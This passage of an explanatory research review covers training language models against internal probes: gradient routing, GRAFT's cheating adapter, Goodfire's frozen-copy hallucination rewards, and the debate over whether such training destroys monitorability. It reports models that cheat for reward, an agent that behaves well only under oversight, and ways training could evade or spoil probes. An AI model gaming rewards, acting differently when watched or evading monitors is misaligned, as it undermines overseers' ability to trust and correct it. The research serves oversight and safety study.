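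Byrnes later added that reward can still make a deceptive plan more common if the plan already exists, the detector misses it, and the person or system happens to carry it out. Reward can also strengthen a partial version and gradually improve it. The separation removes only the gradient that would create such a plan by directly changing the beliefs. Byrnes thinks the approach is worth studying but accepts that it may not be viable.

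He also calls the separation a huge difference between brains and language models. A language model has no known set of parameters that holds only desires, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates the parameters that represent facts along with those that influence choices. So his argument doesn't show that adding a probe's score to a language model's reward is safe.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that people read others' feelings reliably because accurate beliefs about feelings are useful in many situations. Byrnes replied that usefulness keeps the beliefs accurate but doesn't keep the reward system connected to them. Another commenter found the mechanism plausible for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that the brain has one for caring about other people's mental states.

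### How gradient routing chooses what each example trains

A further comment suggested using gradient routing to create the missing division in language models, so that rewards based on a probe would update only the parameters responsible for desires. The comment left open whether such parameters exist, whether creating them would make the model less capable, and whether engineers would have to build the division in from the start of pretraining or could find suitable parameters afterwards. Even with the division in place, training might still undermine the probe by a less direct route.

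Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. The engineer labels some training examples and assigns each label a mask, a set of weights on chosen connections in the network.
2. The forward pass runs as usual, with every part of the network taking part.
3. In the backward pass, the software multiplies the gradient at each masked connection by the weight for that example. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a weight of 0 blocks it.
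4. The optimizer updates whichever parameters the gradient still reaches.

For an activation a and a mask weight m, the code computes

m × a + (1 − m) × sg(a)

The value is always a, but the gradient is multiplied by m. Setting m = 0 for some examples stops the gradient for only those examples. After training, the engineer can delete the part that learned from the labelled examples.

Deletion can work even when many relevant examples have no label. Suppose a network outputs u + v, with both weights starting at 0, and an unwanted skill requires an output of 1. Labelled examples train only v and bring it to 0.9. Unlabelled examples then train both weights equally to correct the remaining error of 0.1, so u ends at 0.05 and v at 0.95. Deleting v leaves an output of 0.05, compared with 0.5 if every example had trained both weights.

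Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It depends on the forward path staying open, because v must already reduce the error on unlabelled examples. They found no absorption in a method that sends labelled and unlabelled text through separate modules.

### Early experiments with gradient routing

In their simplest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalised large values in the code. A new decoder trained on the second half of the code alone could reconstruct only the digits 5 to 9.

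In language models, the method also affected words that had not been labelled. When the researchers routed the word "California" to a single internal dimension, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. They then tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 related words to a small region and deleting it. The deletion also badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary text, so they restored some of that performance with a little more training. Even after they retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss on virology text was 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text.

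The experiment closest to Byrnes's proposal used reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. The reward function could distinguish the two only in episodes with oversight, and the agent could see which episodes those were. In those episodes, the update trained a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on where the agent had gone. After training, the diamond module controlled the agent. With oversight in 5% of episodes, this agent performed about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight. Ordinary reward training taught the agent to avoid the ghost under oversight but to seek nearby ghosts otherwise.

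The environment was tiny, and the method was sensitive to the choice of examples, regions and mask weights. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a more basic problem with routing repeated text to particular neurons. The language model performed worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were deleted, apparently because some neurons need to be trained on all the text.

### Larger models and less leakage

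In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compute all the gradients normally, then set those of the protected parameters to zero. The earlier approach blocked the gradient at an activation, which also stops it from reaching earlier layers and can leave some parameters after the activation unprotected.

In one test, researchers removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, the protected parameters learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a separate test, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed the equivalent of 5% to 6% more computation to learn the same amount of general knowledge. Restoring the lost knowledge took 350 steps of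 further training on biology, compared with 50 for a method that removes knowledge after training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each specialised topic has its own module, which the developer can switch off for users who shouldn't have that knowledge. One training run can replace training several models on different data. In a test with children's stories, the model did about as well as separately trained models at learning the topics it was supposed to keep.

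The isolation is deliberately incomplete. In the model for virology, cybersecurity and other specialised subjects, each batch of specialised text also had a 50% chance of training the shared parameters. Allowing more of these updates improves the specialised skills but makes them harder to remove.

### Using a monitor without changing the reward

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to determine which parameters learn from each attempt at a task, not how much reward the attempt earns. The method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained language model and adds two small adapters to every layer, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the cheating adapter learns from it, with a doubled gradient. Otherwise both adapters learn. Some additional updates train the intended adapter alone,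 so that it will work after the engineer deletes the cheating adapter.

The reward does not depend on the monitor, so an attempt gets no extra reward for escaping detection. Adam would normally largely cancel the doubling of the gradient, so Ward and colleagues modify the optimizer slightly to estimate the usual gradient size before routing.

GRAFT was tested on an 8-billion-parameter model playing an arithmetic game in which several kinds of cheating earned full reward, but the monitor could detect only one kind.

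| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Penalty when the monitor detects cheating | About 26% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, then one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Almost none |

The final GRAFT model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the game where cheating was impossible. The row without routing shows that deleting an arbitrary adapter isn't enough.

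GRAFT can also fail. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest successes to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the cheating adapter and be lost when it is removed, and what that adapter learns from detected cheating may not carry over to other kinds of cheating. Ward and colleagues often found worse task performance with GRAFT than with a penalty. They also chose environments in which penalties failed, so their results do not show how often GRAFT would be the better choice.

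This work partly answers one question from the comments on Byrnes's post, because the two adapters were added after pretraining. But GRAFT separates intended behaviour from cheating, not desires from beliefs. Its monitors also check what the model writes rather than its activations. A developer who combined GRAFT with a probe would still need to test whether the probe remained accurate.

### Goodfire's reward from a frozen copy

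In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding neural networks, used the frozen-copy arrangement to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. The researchers used a more capable model with web search to label claims in Gemma's answers and grade attempts to correct them, then trained four probes on these labels. One probe finds factual claims, one estimates whether each claim is false, and the other two grade retractions and corrections.

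When the probes flag a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate conversation. A frozen copy of the original model processes the response, and the probe for retractions or corrections grades the response from the copy's activations. The original model also grades the response in text for readability and staying on topic, and the reward is the product of the three grades. Reinforcement learning changes only the answering model's parameters, leaving the reward probes and the copy they read fixed.

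The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its original answers.
- 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest more accurate.
- 13 came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves.

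Most of the reduction depended on running the probes alongside the model and inserting corrections. The original model, without reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and corrections.

The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The system checks whether more of them correct the claim or retract it, then uses the response of the more common type with the best probe score. Selecting by probe score could favor responses that exploit the probe's errors, and the frozen copy does not prevent this. In a separate test with the original model, however, the share of successful responses kept rising up to 256 samples.

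Grading the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800. Grading them with the model that supplied the labels, with web search, would have cost an estimated $344,000.

### Checks for gaming

Prasad and colleagues found that the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), so a drop in the number of claims doesn't explain the reduction in hallucinations. When the system inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1, which they attribute to the corrections making the model more cautious. In 1,000 blind comparisons, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

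They also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. The system fixed or retracted about as many false claims either way, which suggests that training had not made those activations harder for the probes to read. This check used a single training run.

The same grader supplied the probes' training labels and scored the final evaluation, so training could have exploited errors shared by the grader and the probes. Prasad and colleagues checked many results by hand to reduce this risk. They conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, but acknowledge that more training could change that.

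*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train a model that writes practice tasks for other models. A probe on a frozen reference model scores each task, so the task writer cannot raise its reward by changing the activations the probe reads. The paper reports that a probe can be accurate on test examples but useless as a reward if it gives almost the same score to every task the task writer currently produces.

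### Sending gradients through a probe that keeps learning

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests passing the gradient through the probe into the model, the arrangement that seems most vulnerable to the objection. The experiments compare fixed probes with probes that are trained further after every model update. A second loss limits changes to the model's ordinary answers.

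In the tests on harmful requests, training against fixed probes brought the probe loss to zero, but the models still often gave harmful help. Training against continuously updated probes substantially reduced harmful answers. It also raised the honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, in a separate test of whether a model would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

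Linear probes trained from scratch after this training detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models. For dishonesty, their AUC was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that training on internal readings always destroys them. However, the new probes used examples similar to those in training, and the tests don't cover much stronger optimization.

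The training also sometimes changed behaviour in ways a developer would not want. Models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused a dangerous request openly. They often answered a harmless question instead or produced broken text. The probe loss penalised signs of harmfulness but didn't specify a good answer. In the honesty experiments, the models' answers stayed coherent and relevant.

### The case for and against this research

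Neel Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that some goals may be easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behaviour, such as acting for the right reason and not only because the model can tell that someone is watching. All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Nanda adds that a probe need not withstand every possible form of evasion, because it may be enough that the intended behaviour is easier to learn than evasion.

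Critics in the comments want to reserve interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, for testing. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning and its activations. If the developer also trains on the activations, a reassuring result from checking them could mean that the model behaves well or that the check no longer works. One critic also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it hides bad behaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the method's critics.

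Nanda replies that interpretability includes many tools, and training against one may leave others intact. He also doubts that current tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test, since he does not yet trust any lie detector for language models. He worries more about regularly retrained probes than fixed ones, because retraining might teach a model to be hard to probe in general. The experiments with continuously updated probes, published seven months later, did not show that effect.

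The discussion also did not settle whether using only the probe's score is safer than sending a gradient through the probe. Nanda considers using only the score less worrying. One commenter expects the opposite, because a gradient through one probe might spoil only that probe, while learning from rewards might spoil others too. In its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire agrees that simply sending gradients through a probe makes the probe less effective. It proposes training with tools that need little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones, but acknowledges that this is still hypothetical. Many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so training that defeats one could also weaken the tools reserved for testing.
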